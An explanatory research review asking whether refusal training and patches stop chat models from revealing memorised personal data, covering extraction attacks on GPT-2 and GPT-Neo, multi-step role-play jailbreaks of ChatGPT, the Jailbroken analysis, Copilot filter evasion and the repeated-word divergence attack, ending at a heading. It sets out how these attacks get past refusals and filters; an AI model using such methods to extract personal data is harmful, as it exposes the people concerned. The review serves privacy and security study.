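# Whether safety training and patches stop chat models from revealing private data

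## How chat models come to hold private data, and what is meant to protect it

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, much of it from the public web. That writing includes personal data, which is information tied to an identifiable person, such as an email address or phone number. A model can memorise some of its training text, meaning that it retains the text in a form a user can recover word for word. Researchers call an attempt to recover it an extraction attack. In 2021 researchers published an extraction attack that obtained contact details from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Since 2023 developers have trained chatbots such as ChatGPT to refuse requests for personal data, and have blocked particular attacks after researchers reported them. How well these measures protect personal data depends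 on where the data is stored and how it got there.

### How text ends up in the weights

Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes training as a completion exercise repeated across millions of sentences. The model predicts the next token, and the training procedure then slightly adjusts its weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more likely. For most sentences, the model learns grammar, facts and style, because these also help it predict many other sentences. But knowing English doesn't help the model predict the last six digits of a phone number, so its error on those digits falls only if the weights come to encode them.

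The same OpenAI page states that models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. This is true in the sense that a model contains no file of sentences. But if its weights make the next word of a training passage nearly certain at every step, the model will reproduce that passage exactly.

Repetition in the training data and model size have the best-documented effects on what a model memorises. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the GPT-Neo models, an open family trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They gave each model the opening of a passage from the Pile and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The success rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies of the passage in the training data, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. On a sample chosen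 to over-represent repeated text, a tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, completed 33% of the sequences from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token one, so some memorised text appears only when the prompt is long enough.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models complete more passages simply because they are better at predicting text of any kind. They ran GPT-2, which had trained on different data, on the same passages. It completed about 6% of them, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of the difference looks like memory. The passages were of every sort, so these figures are not rates for personal data.

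A more controlled experiment, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), did use personal data, though the data was invented. It trained models from scratch on text that included biographies containing email addresses and identification numbers, each inserted up to 256 times. With 16 copies in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a model with 8 billion weights supplied a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained much of the rest of the biography. Accuracy dropped considerably when the prompt gave only the name. The same number of copies produced weaker memorization in a corpus five times as large, and a model with 1 billion weights needed more copies than the larger model to memorize the material. Material that appeared only in the first quarter of training could no longer be recovered at the end.

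On this evidence, an address that appears once on an obscure page is at much lower risk than one pasted into the footer of a hundred documents. The copies need not be identical. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes work in which models piece together a memorised sequence from partly overlapping versions. These curves can't tell us how much a current chat model has memorised, because such models are probably much larger than the ones in these experiments and train on far more text, and the two differences have opposite effects.

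### What counts as memorised

Extraction research needs a definition of memorisation that an outsider can test. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) define a training example as memorised if someone without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model output that example exactly. They count a match only if it runs to at least 50 tokens, about 38 words, verbatim.

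The length of a match matters because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, it produces the whole passage about 60% of the time. If it gives each a probability of one half, which is still a confident prediction in ordinary prose, the chance falls below one in a quadrillion. Short matches can occur without memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with similar passages written after its training ended, which it cannot have memorised. For 10-token continuations, the rate of exact matches on the new passages was about 24% of the rate on the old ones. At 50 tokens, exact matches on the new passages almost vanished. If the prompt already contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it, a match of any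 length is not evidence of memorisation, because models copy new text just as well.

Cooper and colleagues also distinguish text that a model has memorised from text that anyone could realistically extract. They found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised 68.5% of the novel *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The rest of the memorised text is in the weights in some statistical sense, but its probability is so low that sampling would practically never produce it.

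An email address is much shorter than 50 tokens, so tests for personal data cannot rely on the usual threshold. They check instead for an exact match with the true address, but this can count a correct guess as a leak. Suppose every address at an invented company, Harrow Lamps, consists of first name, full stop, last name and the company's domain. A language model that has learned this rule could work out the address of an employee called Ines Varga even if her address had never been in the training data.

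In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) tested GPT-Neo models on 3,238 email addresses from a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. They excluded addresses at Enron's own domain because those followed a predictable pattern. When the prompt included the domain and five examples, the largest model they tried got 37% of addresses right, while a simple rule for combining names got 47%. In a different test, the prompt was the 200 tokens that preceded the address in the training data. The same model recovered 285 addresses (8.8%), and 42 of these are hard to explain as guesses because they fitted no standard pattern.

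Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, go further and argue that earlier work mostly measured guessing. Across 32 languages, they scored how much of each address or phone number the prompt already gave away. Nearly all successful recoveries came from prompts that gave away much of the answer. Many of the phone numbers, for instance, followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. Once they excluded such cases, recovery fell to almost nothing. This is a good reason to distrust headline leak rates that lack a control, but weaker evidence that models hold little personal data, because the control also excludes memorised addresses that happen to follow a pattern. The models were also older open ones with at most 13 billion weights, and Luo and colleagues did not try fine-tuning or attacks that use the weights directly.

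### From base model to chat model

The first stage of training, pre-training, is the next-token exercise described above. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the top half of a contact page, it will write the bottom half, because its training rewarded reproducing memorised pages. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of extending it. In a further stage, they reward answers that people rate highly under a set of guidelines. Safety training is part of these later stages and teaches the resulting aligned chat model to decline certain requests, including requests for private information about individuals.

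None of this requires removing private data from the model. The later training stages adjust the same weights, and the adjustment that turns "here is the number" into a refusal changes the model's answer but may leave the number stored in the weights. Nasr and colleagues give a first indication of how much such training can change a model's output. They prompted the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, and 0.02% of the tokens it generated belonged to 50-token passages copied from the web. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model tuned to follow instructions but not to converse, the share was 0.85%, about 40 times as high. These figures cover web text in general, not specifically personal data. The comparison is also imperfect, because OpenAI has not published the size of either model and the chat format itself interferes with such prompts. Later attacks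 on the same chat model give much stronger evidence that it retains text it does not normally reveal.

Memorised data can survive later stages of training. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) tested whether 319 programming examples that a model had memorised during fine-tuning survived the next stage, reinforcement learning. More of the memorised code remained when training used a stronger KL penalty, a setting that penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Finished chat models also show signs of retaining information they refuse to give. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), simple classifiers could often decode withheld answers from a model's internal states.

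*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) distinguishes capability, what a model can reproduce, from propensity, what it tends to reproduce, and measures both on three open base models. The models reproduced far less training text when prompted with ordinary sentences than when prompted with the actual openings of training documents. With no prompt, however, they reproduced about as much as with those openings, or more, in three of four pairings of model and training corpus, though most of this text was licences, code and templates. Propensity therefore depends heavily on the input, and a low rate of reproduction under normal questions is poor evidence of the rate under abnormal ones.

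### Where a defence can sit

A developer can act on the training data, on the weights, on the model's trained behaviour or on software around the model.

Protection starts with the training data. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) lists the exclusion of sites that aggregate personal information, the removal of duplicates, and a tool called Privacy Filter that masks personal details before training. For current models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* also mentions deduplication and filtering to reduce personal information. There is solid evidence for deduplication. In one experiment reviewed in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on the original data generated ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data. But filters miss some personal information, and OpenAI's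 *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* acknowledges that some of its data may include it.

Some defences act on the model's weights, where training data can be stored. Differential privacy limits how much any single example can influence the weights during training, and unlearning is meant to remove stored data afterwards.

OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, even when that information is available online, and that further training discourages them from repeating training data. To refuse a request, the model has to recognise it as one for private data. Refusal training works best on direct prompts, such as a plain question about a named person's phone number. An indirect prompt, which uses role play or an unrelated task to get the same information, may not resemble anything in the refusal training.

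The last place to add protection is outside the model. An input filter blocks prompts that match some pattern, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also lists query monitoring, which looks for suspicious use over many requests. Developers can add a filter within days of a reported problem without retraining the model, so filters are the natural form for a patch, but a filter stops only what its developers thought to describe.

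### Where leaked data comes from, and who is after it

A real phone number in a chatbot's answer may come from the model's weights, where it was memorised during training, from the current conversation, or from a live search. The conversation can include uploaded files, hidden instructions from the developer and notes that the product keeps as memory between sessions. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) reports that OpenAI uses one crawler to collect pages for training and another for ChatGPT's search function. Deleting a number from the training data does not stop search from finding it, and a test that leaves search switched on cannot show that the model memorised it. Data from conversations can also end up in the weights, because OpenAI trains on some users' chats unless they opt out. OpenAI says it first separates the chats from the accounts and filters out identifying information.

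Attackers have different levels of access to a model. Someone with chat access can only send messages and read replies, and must get past every defence the developer has put in place. A customer of a fine-tuning service can train the developer's model further on examples they choose, which can change its trained behaviour. Someone who has the weights, which anyone can get for an open model, can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it however they like, so the only defences left are those in the training data and the weights.

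An attacker's success also depends on prior knowledge and persistence. *PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attackers who know only the target's name from those who also have details of other people in the training data, or the exact text that preceded the target's address. In its tests on open models, repeated and varied queries raised the extraction rate up to fivefold over a single attempt.

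An untargeted attack succeeds if it recovers any memorised text, while a targeted attack must recover a chosen document or a chosen person's data, which is usually much harder. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the largest model gave the right email address for 1.24% of people with the best of several prompts built around a name, compared with 8.8% when prompted with the original surrounding text. An untargeted attack is enough for a spammer, who can use any address, but not for someone looking for a particular person. A low success rate for named targets therefore does little to protect people whose data an untargeted attack could recover.

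## Direct questions answered, refused and answered again, 2021 to 2023

Until 2023, researchers ran extraction attacks on base models, so they did not have to get past a refusal. The hard part was finding an input that led to memorised text, and then recognising that text in the rest of the output.

### Asking base models

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known early method and was presented at a security conference in 2021. It targeted the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. The model's error on individual training passages can be far lower than its average error, which was only about 10% lower on training text than on new text. Because that average difference was small, many people expected such a model to memorise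 very little.

For the attack, the team first used GPT-2 to generate 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each. A third had no prompt, a third had no prompt but extra randomness in the opening words, and a third were prompted with a few words of ordinary web text. The team then looked for memorised passages. Ranking passages by the probability GPT-2 gave them worked badly, because the model also gives high probability to dull text, such as one phrase repeated many times. So the team compared GPT-2's probability with a second measure of predictability, such as how far a file-compression program could shrink the passage. If a passage compresses poorly but GPT-2 gives it high probability, it was probably in the model's training data.

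The researchers combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, and took 100 highly ranked passages from each of the 18 combinations. They searched the web for all 1,800 passages, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. Of these, 604 were memorised. The best combination produced 67 memorised passages out of 100, compared with 9 when text was generated without a prompt and ranked by probability alone.

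Most of the 604 passages were news stories, error logs, licences and similar text. Outside the news stories, 46 passages named individuals. Another 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another contained six people's usernames, from a chat log that appeared in a single training document.

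The count of sixteen private individuals isn't a leak rate. The team inspected only 1,800 of the 600,000 passages, so the real total is almost certainly higher, and the attack was untargeted. All the data came from the public web, but Carlini and colleagues say the harm comes from repeating it in a different context. The person with the fax number had posted those details as the contact for a software project, and a model might produce them in unrelated text.

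The team extracted 273 of the memorised passages with prompts of a few words of web text. None reappeared reliably when the team used the same few words again, but nearly all reappeared when the prompt contained all the text before the memorised part. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't hold the data, which matters for every later test of a defence.

In one of their GPT-Neo tests, a targeted attack, Huang and colleagues gave a person's name in each prompt and tried to get the model to produce that person's email address. The targets were 3,238 addresses from the Enron archive. Plain requests almost never worked. The largest model got one address right when the prompt was a sentence that gave the name and stopped where the address should come, and one when the prompt was laid out like a form.

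The best prompt imitated the way names and addresses appear in forwarded emails, and it got 40 addresses right. A shorter version, without the line that marks the start of a forwarded message, got none. That line contains no information about the person, so its effect suggests that the model has memorised stretches of text and needs enough of the surrounding words to recall them, rather than having learned which address belongs to whom. Huang and colleagues conclude that these models are good at memorisation and poor at association, their term for linking a piece of personal data to its owner.

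To control for guessing, they also tried the best prompt on the same number of Enron-archive addresses that did not appear in the training text. It got 0.19% of those right, compared with 1.24% of the addresses the model had trained on, so guessing would account for about six of the 40. The 40 also appeared more often in the archive, with a median of about 20 times against 6 for the whole set.

Before safety training, a direct question to a base model usually failed because the model was bad at matching contact details to their owners, not because it declined to answer. This gave some protection to people who had posted their details online, but there was little reason to expect that to last as models improved.

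### What OpenAI said its models would refuse

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges in a short section on privacy that the training data may include publicly available personal information, and that the model may have information about people with a large online presence. It also warns that someone could combine the model with outside data to try to identify individuals. The countermeasures it lists include fine-tuning the model to reject such requests, removing personal information from the training data "where feasible", automated tests, and monitoring for users who try to obtain such information.

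A month later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) described the refusals a little more narrowly, as covering requests for the personal information of private individuals. It added that OpenAI responds to people who ask it to delete their information from its systems. By then, Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy.

Neither document reports how often the models refused privacy requests. The April post states that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but it gives no separate figure for personal data.

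A model also can't easily distinguish public figures from private individuals. A name alone isn't enough to tell a senator from a plumber, and many people are public in only one respect, such as a professor whose office number is on a university page. OpenAI now describes the rule more broadly, as covering private information about "real people", and gives addresses and contact information as examples.

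### ChatGPT refuses, then answers

Within weeks, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran the first full test of these refusals in *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*. They questioned gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model available to developers in March 2023. They did not test GPT-4, but the older model had also received safety training and also refused.

Because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, the team had to use personal data that had probably been in it. They took 100 frequently appearing addresses at Enron's own domain from the Enron archive, then discarded 12 that belonged to organisational accounts, leaving 88. From the same archive they added 100 infrequent addresses at other domains and 300 phone numbers with their owners' names. They also collected 50 email addresses and 50 phone numbers from the web pages of computer science professors at universities around the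 world.

The researchers compared three kinds of prompt. In the direct prompt, they gave the person's name and some indication of where the person worked, and asked for the address or number. In the role-play prompt, they first asked the model to act as a version of itself without restrictions, then asked the direct question after it replied. The third, which they called multi-step, was a staged dialogue containing the role-play request, a reply they had written in which the model accepted the role, and the question. They ended it by encouraging the model to guess if it did not know the answer.

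A chat model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an email address the next. The team therefore collected five answers to each question. They counted how often at least one was right, because an attacker who can check the answers, for example by sending an email, needs only one correct answer. For an attacker who can't check, they used majority voting, taking the most frequent of the five as the final answer.

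| Prompt | Frequent Enron addresses: final answer right (of 88) | Frequent Enron addresses: right at least once in five tries (of 88) | Infrequent addresses: final answer right (of 100) | Faculty addresses: final answer right (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Role play | 26 | 54 | 0 | 2 |
| Multi-step | 37 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Multi-step with majority voting | 52 | 69 | 0 | 2 |

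The multi-step prompt removed the refusal almost completely. On a single try, none of the 88 direct questions about frequent addresses produced anything that looked like an email address, but 85 did with the multi-step prompt. For infrequent addresses, the count rose from 1 in 100 to 97 in 100.

The attack got the model to answer much more often than it got a correct answer. All 97 of the addresses it produced for the infrequent group were wrong. It recovered 2 of the 50 faculty addresses, or 7 if any of five tries counts. Li and colleagues recovered no complete phone number from either source. The model also produced phone numbers less often, answering for only 101 of the 300 Enron numbers under the multi-step prompt. In a minority of cases, an answer shared at least six consecutive digits with the true number. Those were usually the area code and the next three digits, which colleagues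 in one office are likely to share, so they reveal little about any one person.

The direct prompt was less safe than its score of zero suggests. When the team asked five times about each person, the model gave the right address for 7 of the 88 people, or 7.95%. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 1.6% chance. At that rate, a test that asked once about each of the 88 addresses would find nothing roughly a quarter of the time. A developer who ran such a test could easily conclude that the model always refused, even though an attacker would get some addresses with a short script that repeated the questions.

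The team repeated part of the experiment on three small open chat models. None gave a correct address in reply to a direct prompt. Under the multi-step prompt, Meta's Llama 2 produced 28 addresses for the 88 Enron employees, of which 8 were right. Vicuna produced 59, of which 3 were right. Guanaco gave only 3 answers for that group, all wrong.

### How much of it was guessing

The headline result, 52 of 88, is for addresses at Enron's own domain. Huang and colleagues had excluded these from their study as too easy to guess, and *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT models, used a version of the data that also excluded them. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that success on such addresses does not necessarily mean the model memorised them.

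Their data can't show whether the model memorised the Enron addresses or guessed them, because the two groups of addresses differ in two ways. The frequent addresses were easier to memorise because they appeared more often in the archive, and easier to guess because they followed a known format. Either explanation predicts many successes in that group and few in the other. The paper reports neither of two simple controls that would have helped. One is to test how often a simple rule that joins first and last names produces the right address, as Huang and colleagues did. The other is to ask about invented employees, since a model that confidently supplies addresses for them is following the format.

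Unlike Li and colleagues, I don't think the improvement from majority voting is further evidence of memorisation, because voting would also help a model that was applying a format rule. Such a model would give the same address in most of its five answers and make different mistakes in the rest, so the vote would usually pick the address that follows the rule. The multi-step prompt also invited the model to guess.

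An appendix contains better evidence of memorisation. The team gave the model the sender, recipient, date, subject and identifying number of 50 Enron emails and asked for the text. This mostly failed, and answers to the multi-step prompt contained only about 12% of the words in the originals. But the model reproduced one email of about 140 words verbatim. That is far too long to be a coincidence, so at least part of the Enron archive must have been in ChatGPT's training data. The email was office correspondence about planning a trip, not contact details. It makes it plausible that the model had also memorised some of the 88 addresses, but does not show this for any particular one.

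Later work by Luo and colleagues gives more reason for caution. When they asked base models for the email addresses of named people, about 80% of the correct answers were at very common public domains, mostly Gmail, and closely resembled the person's name. The models could also produce correct addresses for people who were not in the training data, if the address could be guessed from the name. To work around this problem, *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) adds two versions of the Enron data. One takes names from the message records instead of from the addresses themselves, and the other also excludes Enron's domain. *Sleeping Secrets* cautions that names and addresses may still resemble each other even in the second version.

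The study by Li and colleagues is strong evidence that ChatGPT's refusals were easy to get around, but weak evidence about how much personal data it had memorised. An attacker can use an Enron employee's email address whether ChatGPT remembered it or guessed it correctly. But the attacker could have guessed it too, and ChatGPT's failures on infrequent addresses and phone numbers suggest that it added little where guessing didn't work.

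### When the chatbot can search

Li and colleagues also tested New Bing, Microsoft's combination of a chat model and a search engine, between March and May 2023. New Bing frequently answered direct prompts, so no role play was necessary. It gave the right email address for 47 of 50 professors and the right phone number for 24 of 50. In samples of 20 addresses from each Enron group, it got 17 of the frequent ones and 3 of the infrequent ones right.

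New Bing probably got nearly all of this from search. The pages it cited closely matched ordinary Bing results, and for professors it typically read the address from their own page. Some correct answers were personal addresses at domains unrelated to the university. The data was already public, so these figures don't measure the same kind of leak as the ChatGPT results.

New Bing made it easier to collect email addresses. Some people write theirs with "[at]" instead of "@" so that automated collectors will miss it, and New Bing restored one such address on request. It could also supply addresses without being given names. When asked to list people at Enron with their addresses, it gave 21 pairs, all correct. For two universities, 14 of 21 pairs were correct, and for other domains, 3 of 10. Li and colleagues worried most that a system would next combine scattered details about one person into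 a profile.

For the professors in the sample, whether a chatbot had search mattered much more than how clever the prompt was. The best attack on ChatGPT, which had no search, found 2 of 50 faculty addresses, while a polite question to New Bing, which had it, found 47.

### Two explanations for the failures

The Li study shows that a refusal can fail but does not explain why. The most influential explanation is in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. *Jailbroken* traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train chat models, which it calls competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Its main experiments test harmful requests, such as help with crimes, but the reasoning also applies to personal data.

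Competing objectives arise because a chat model is trained in stages to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse some requests, and these behaviors can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean breaking an instruction or producing an implausible continuation. Safety training can't simply override the earlier behaviors, because even during that training safety is balanced against other goals. The training objective for InstructGPT, on which GPT-4 builds, includes a penalty for drifting from the earlier model and a term that rewards continued accuracy on pre-training text.

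Wei and colleagues tested this theory with matched pairs of prompts. In one attack, they told GPT-4 to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase, after which a refusal would read strangely. It answered 22% of the harmful requests, but only 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the phrase. In another attack, they set style rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and GPT-4 answered 25%. With the rules reversed, it answered none. These comparisons are more convincing than the attacks alone because the prompts in each pair differ only in the part that should matter if the theory is right.

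The multi-step attack on ChatGPT fits this account well. A plain question about someone's address creates little conflict, because a polite refusal is both what safety training favours and a natural reply. In the staged dialogue, the model has been told to stay in a role and the conversation already contains its apparent agreement, so a refusal would contradict the text immediately before it. The pre-trained habit of continuing text consistently therefore favours giving an address. The invitation to guess probably helped as well, since it turned a request for private data into something like a game. Li and colleagues make the related point in their discussion that training a model to follow instructions works against defending it from attacks that consist of instructions.

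Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model learns abilities in pre-training that its safety training doesn't cover, because safety training uses far fewer and less varied examples. The paper's clearest case is Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read it and answered 34% of harmful requests when both the question and the answer were in that form. The weaker GPT-3.5 answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the question.

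For personal data, this would explain why refusal training works best on direct prompts. A model learns phone numbers from contact pages, email headers and mailing lists in many languages, and an input that resembles one of those may retrieve a number without resembling any question the model has been trained to refuse. The GPT-Neo results suggest that this is a particular problem for privacy. The prompt that looked most like the original emails recovered 40 addresses, while plain questions recovered one or none. If chat models behave similarly, the inputs that best retrieve memorised data are also the ones that refusal training is least likely to cover. Later in 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) described an attack that went further, making ChatGPT depart from its chat style altogether and emit training data.

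*Jailbroken* also includes a test on personal data, in which the researchers wrote two requests and tried them on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with the same attacks as before. GPT-4 answered at least one of the requests without any attack, so the 16 of 29 attacks that were also counted as successes may have contributed nothing. Claude's results are more informative because it refused both plain requests, and 10 of 28 attacks then got an answer. Two requests are a very small sample. The paper's scoring elsewhere also counts any relevant answer as a success, even if it is inaccurate, so this test too measures whether the models refuse, not whether they have memorized personal data.

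The popular role-play prompts all failed on both models in this test, although role play had worked on ChatGPT in the Li study. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically against harmful role play, and none of these prompts worked on Claude in the main experiment. Claude even refused a harmless request framed as role play. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests in the main test set, at least one other attack worked.

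Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data will not solve either problem, because the trade-off between objectives is built into the training method and safety training has to cover every new ability. They also argue that a filter needs to be roughly as capable as the model it protects, because a filter that can't decode a message can't detect a phone number in it.

Their account remains a hypothesis about models whose training they could not inspect, and it is more useful for devising new attacks than for predicting which ones will succeed. Researchers still use it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same two causes and tests whether attacks that a model resists one at a time can succeed when combined.

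## The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT and the filters that followed, 2023 to 2025

In principle, a filter that compares each answer with the training data and blocks any copy should work however the user phrases the question, whereas refusal training depends on the model recognising what the user is asking for. In 2022 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offered an optional filter of this kind with Copilot, its code-writing assistant. It blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code.

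### Blocking exact copies

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested how much protection Copilot's filter gives. With the filter on, Copilot would not complete a famous function from the video game Quake. When the researchers gave the variables French names, Copilot wrote the rest of the function with French names too, and the filter found no match. Copilot's output also got past the filter when nobody was trying to evade it. Given the openings of passages that appear many times in the Pile, Copilot sometimes continued them with a small spelling mistake, a changed capital letter or different spacing, which was enough to avoid an exact match.

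GitHub has not published how its filter works, so these failures could reflect a poor design. Ippolito and colleagues therefore built a filter that is guaranteed to block every exact copy, and ran it on the GPT-Neo models. Before the model outputs a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence that occurs in the training data. If so, the model must pick a different one. To make the check fast, they used a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't there.

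The filter made the output much less similar to the original text at every model size, but some passages still came out nearly intact. In these passages, the model changed a token here and there, which broke up each run of ten tokens, but otherwise reproduced the memorised text. Many of them were lists of numbers.

The study did not look at personal data separately, but the filter has two gaps in protecting it. A phone number or email address is often shorter than ten tokens, so the filter would stop it only if the words around it matched as well. To save space, the index left out sequences that occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, and many people's contact details would fall below that threshold. A developer could index every sequence, but the file would be about 25 times as large, and the filter could still miss contact details shorter than ten tokens.

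Ippolito and colleagues expected that attempts to define near-copies would become a "cat-and-mouse game", because nobody can list every way to restyle a text and more capable models can restyle it in more ways. Their evidence concerned code and well-known documents, but a year later an attack on ChatGPT recovered personal data.

### Making ChatGPT diverge

With ordinary prompts, ChatGPT appeared to have memorised almost nothing. In the Wikipedia-snippet test by Nasr and colleagues, 0.02% of gpt-3.5-turbo's tokens belonged to copied passages, compared with 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Even an open model with only 1.3 billion weights, trained on relatively little text, scored slightly higher than ChatGPT.

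One possible explanation was that ChatGPT had memorised very little. Another was that its chat training kept memorised text out of its answers. Refusals made the second explanation plausible, and so did the chat format. A chat product puts each message in a fixed template and the model starts a new reply after it, so a user can't simply supply half a passage and have the model continue from the last word.

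To tell these apart, the team had to recognise training text that OpenAI had never published. They merged four large public collections of training data, including the Pile, into a 9-terabyte corpus. They indexed every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it, so that software could look up a passage like a word in a dictionary. They kept their usual threshold of 50 matching tokens.

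This gives a lower bound, because it doesn't count text that ChatGPT had trained on but the corpus lacked, or near-copies of the kind that Ippolito and colleagues described. In the 2023 version of the paper, Nasr and colleagues estimated the size of the gap by searching Google by hand for passages from 494 outputs. They found 150 of the outputs on the web, compared with 70 in the corpus. The manual search also accepted nearly exact matches, which explains part of the difference.

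The researchers discovered the attack by accident. According to their blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), one of them was working on another project in July 2023 when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely if a prompt contained a repeated word. The team then wrote a prompt asking the model to repeat one word indefinitely. ChatGPT did so for a while, then switched to unrelated text. The researchers call this divergence. Most of the text was nonsense, but some of it was copied word for word from the web.

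The team spent 200 dollars on queries and recovered 27,171 different memorised passages. The model produced training text about 150 times as often as it did with the Wikipedia snippets, and about three times as often as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did. The recovered text included paragraphs from novels, complete poems, computer code, research paper abstracts and more than 4,000 characters of a website's terms of service.

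A follow-up test gives the best evidence that chat training had hidden the memorized text instead of removing it. The team took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced during divergence and prompted both ChatGPT and the instruct model with all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of the passages exactly, while the instruct model completed 75%. ChatGPT's weights must have encoded these passages, since it had already produced them, but a reasonable test like this one, run on the chat model alone, would have missed nearly all of them.

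Over 93% of the memorised passages appeared only once in the team's output, which suggests that further queries would have kept turning up new ones. Using a standard statistical method based on how often items recur, Nasr and colleagues estimated that at least 1.5 million different memorised 50-token sequences could be extracted. They thought this was much too low, because the same method had underestimated GPT-Neo's memorisation until they had far more data. They suggested a total of hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text, by analogy with GPT-Neo. That figure is little more than an informed guess, because it assumes that two very different models behave alike.

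### How much of it was personal data

The published version of the paper reports that 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs, or 9.5%, contained phone numbers or email addresses. The team counted these with software that looks for strings in the right format. The software makes some mistakes and can't distinguish a real number from an invented one.

The 2023 version used a broader definition that also covered names, birthdays, physical addresses and social media accounts, and it checked each item against the 9-terabyte corpus. By this measure, 16.9% of 15,000 outputs contained memorised personal data. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal data, 85.8% contained some that was in the corpus. The attack worked much better than the role-play attacks of early 2023, when every email address ChatGPT gave for the infrequent Enron group was wrong.

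Still, the check shows only that a string exists on the web. That is good evidence of memorisation for a phone number but weak evidence for a common name, and it doesn't establish that the details in an output belong to the same person. The 2023 paper elsewhere describes recovering the personal data of "dozens of individuals", which is hard to reconcile with 16.9% of 15,000 outputs, or about 2,500, unless many of those outputs contained business contacts, public names or repeats. The number of private people affected is therefore uncertain.

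The attack was also untargeted, and an attacker could influence the output only slightly, by choosing which word to repeat. Some words produced over 100 times as much memorised text as others, partly because they made the model diverge more often. Prompts containing the word "book" or "poem" tended to produce literature.

### Weaker results on other models

All twelve open models the team tested also diverged, some of them frequently, but they almost never produced memorised text afterwards. Two Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, did so in fewer than 0.05% of cases, and the largest model in Meta's first Llama family did so in fewer than 0.14%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, which cost 113 dollars in total. Only 0.35% of the tokens in those divergent outputs came from identifiable training text, which was traced to 23 documents. The attack did not work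 on GPT-4 in the team's tests.

The prompt disrupted many models, but only gpt-3.5-turbo leaked training data on a large scale. Nasr and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trained it on the same text many times over, a common way to improve a small model that is cheap to run. In a separate test on open models, they confirmed that repeated passes over the data make more of it extractable. OpenAI has not disclosed how many passes it used, so this explanation remains a guess for ChatGPT. If it is right, the scale of the leak depended more on the training than on the prompt, and blocking the prompt would not have reduced what the model had memorised.

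### Two filters in three months

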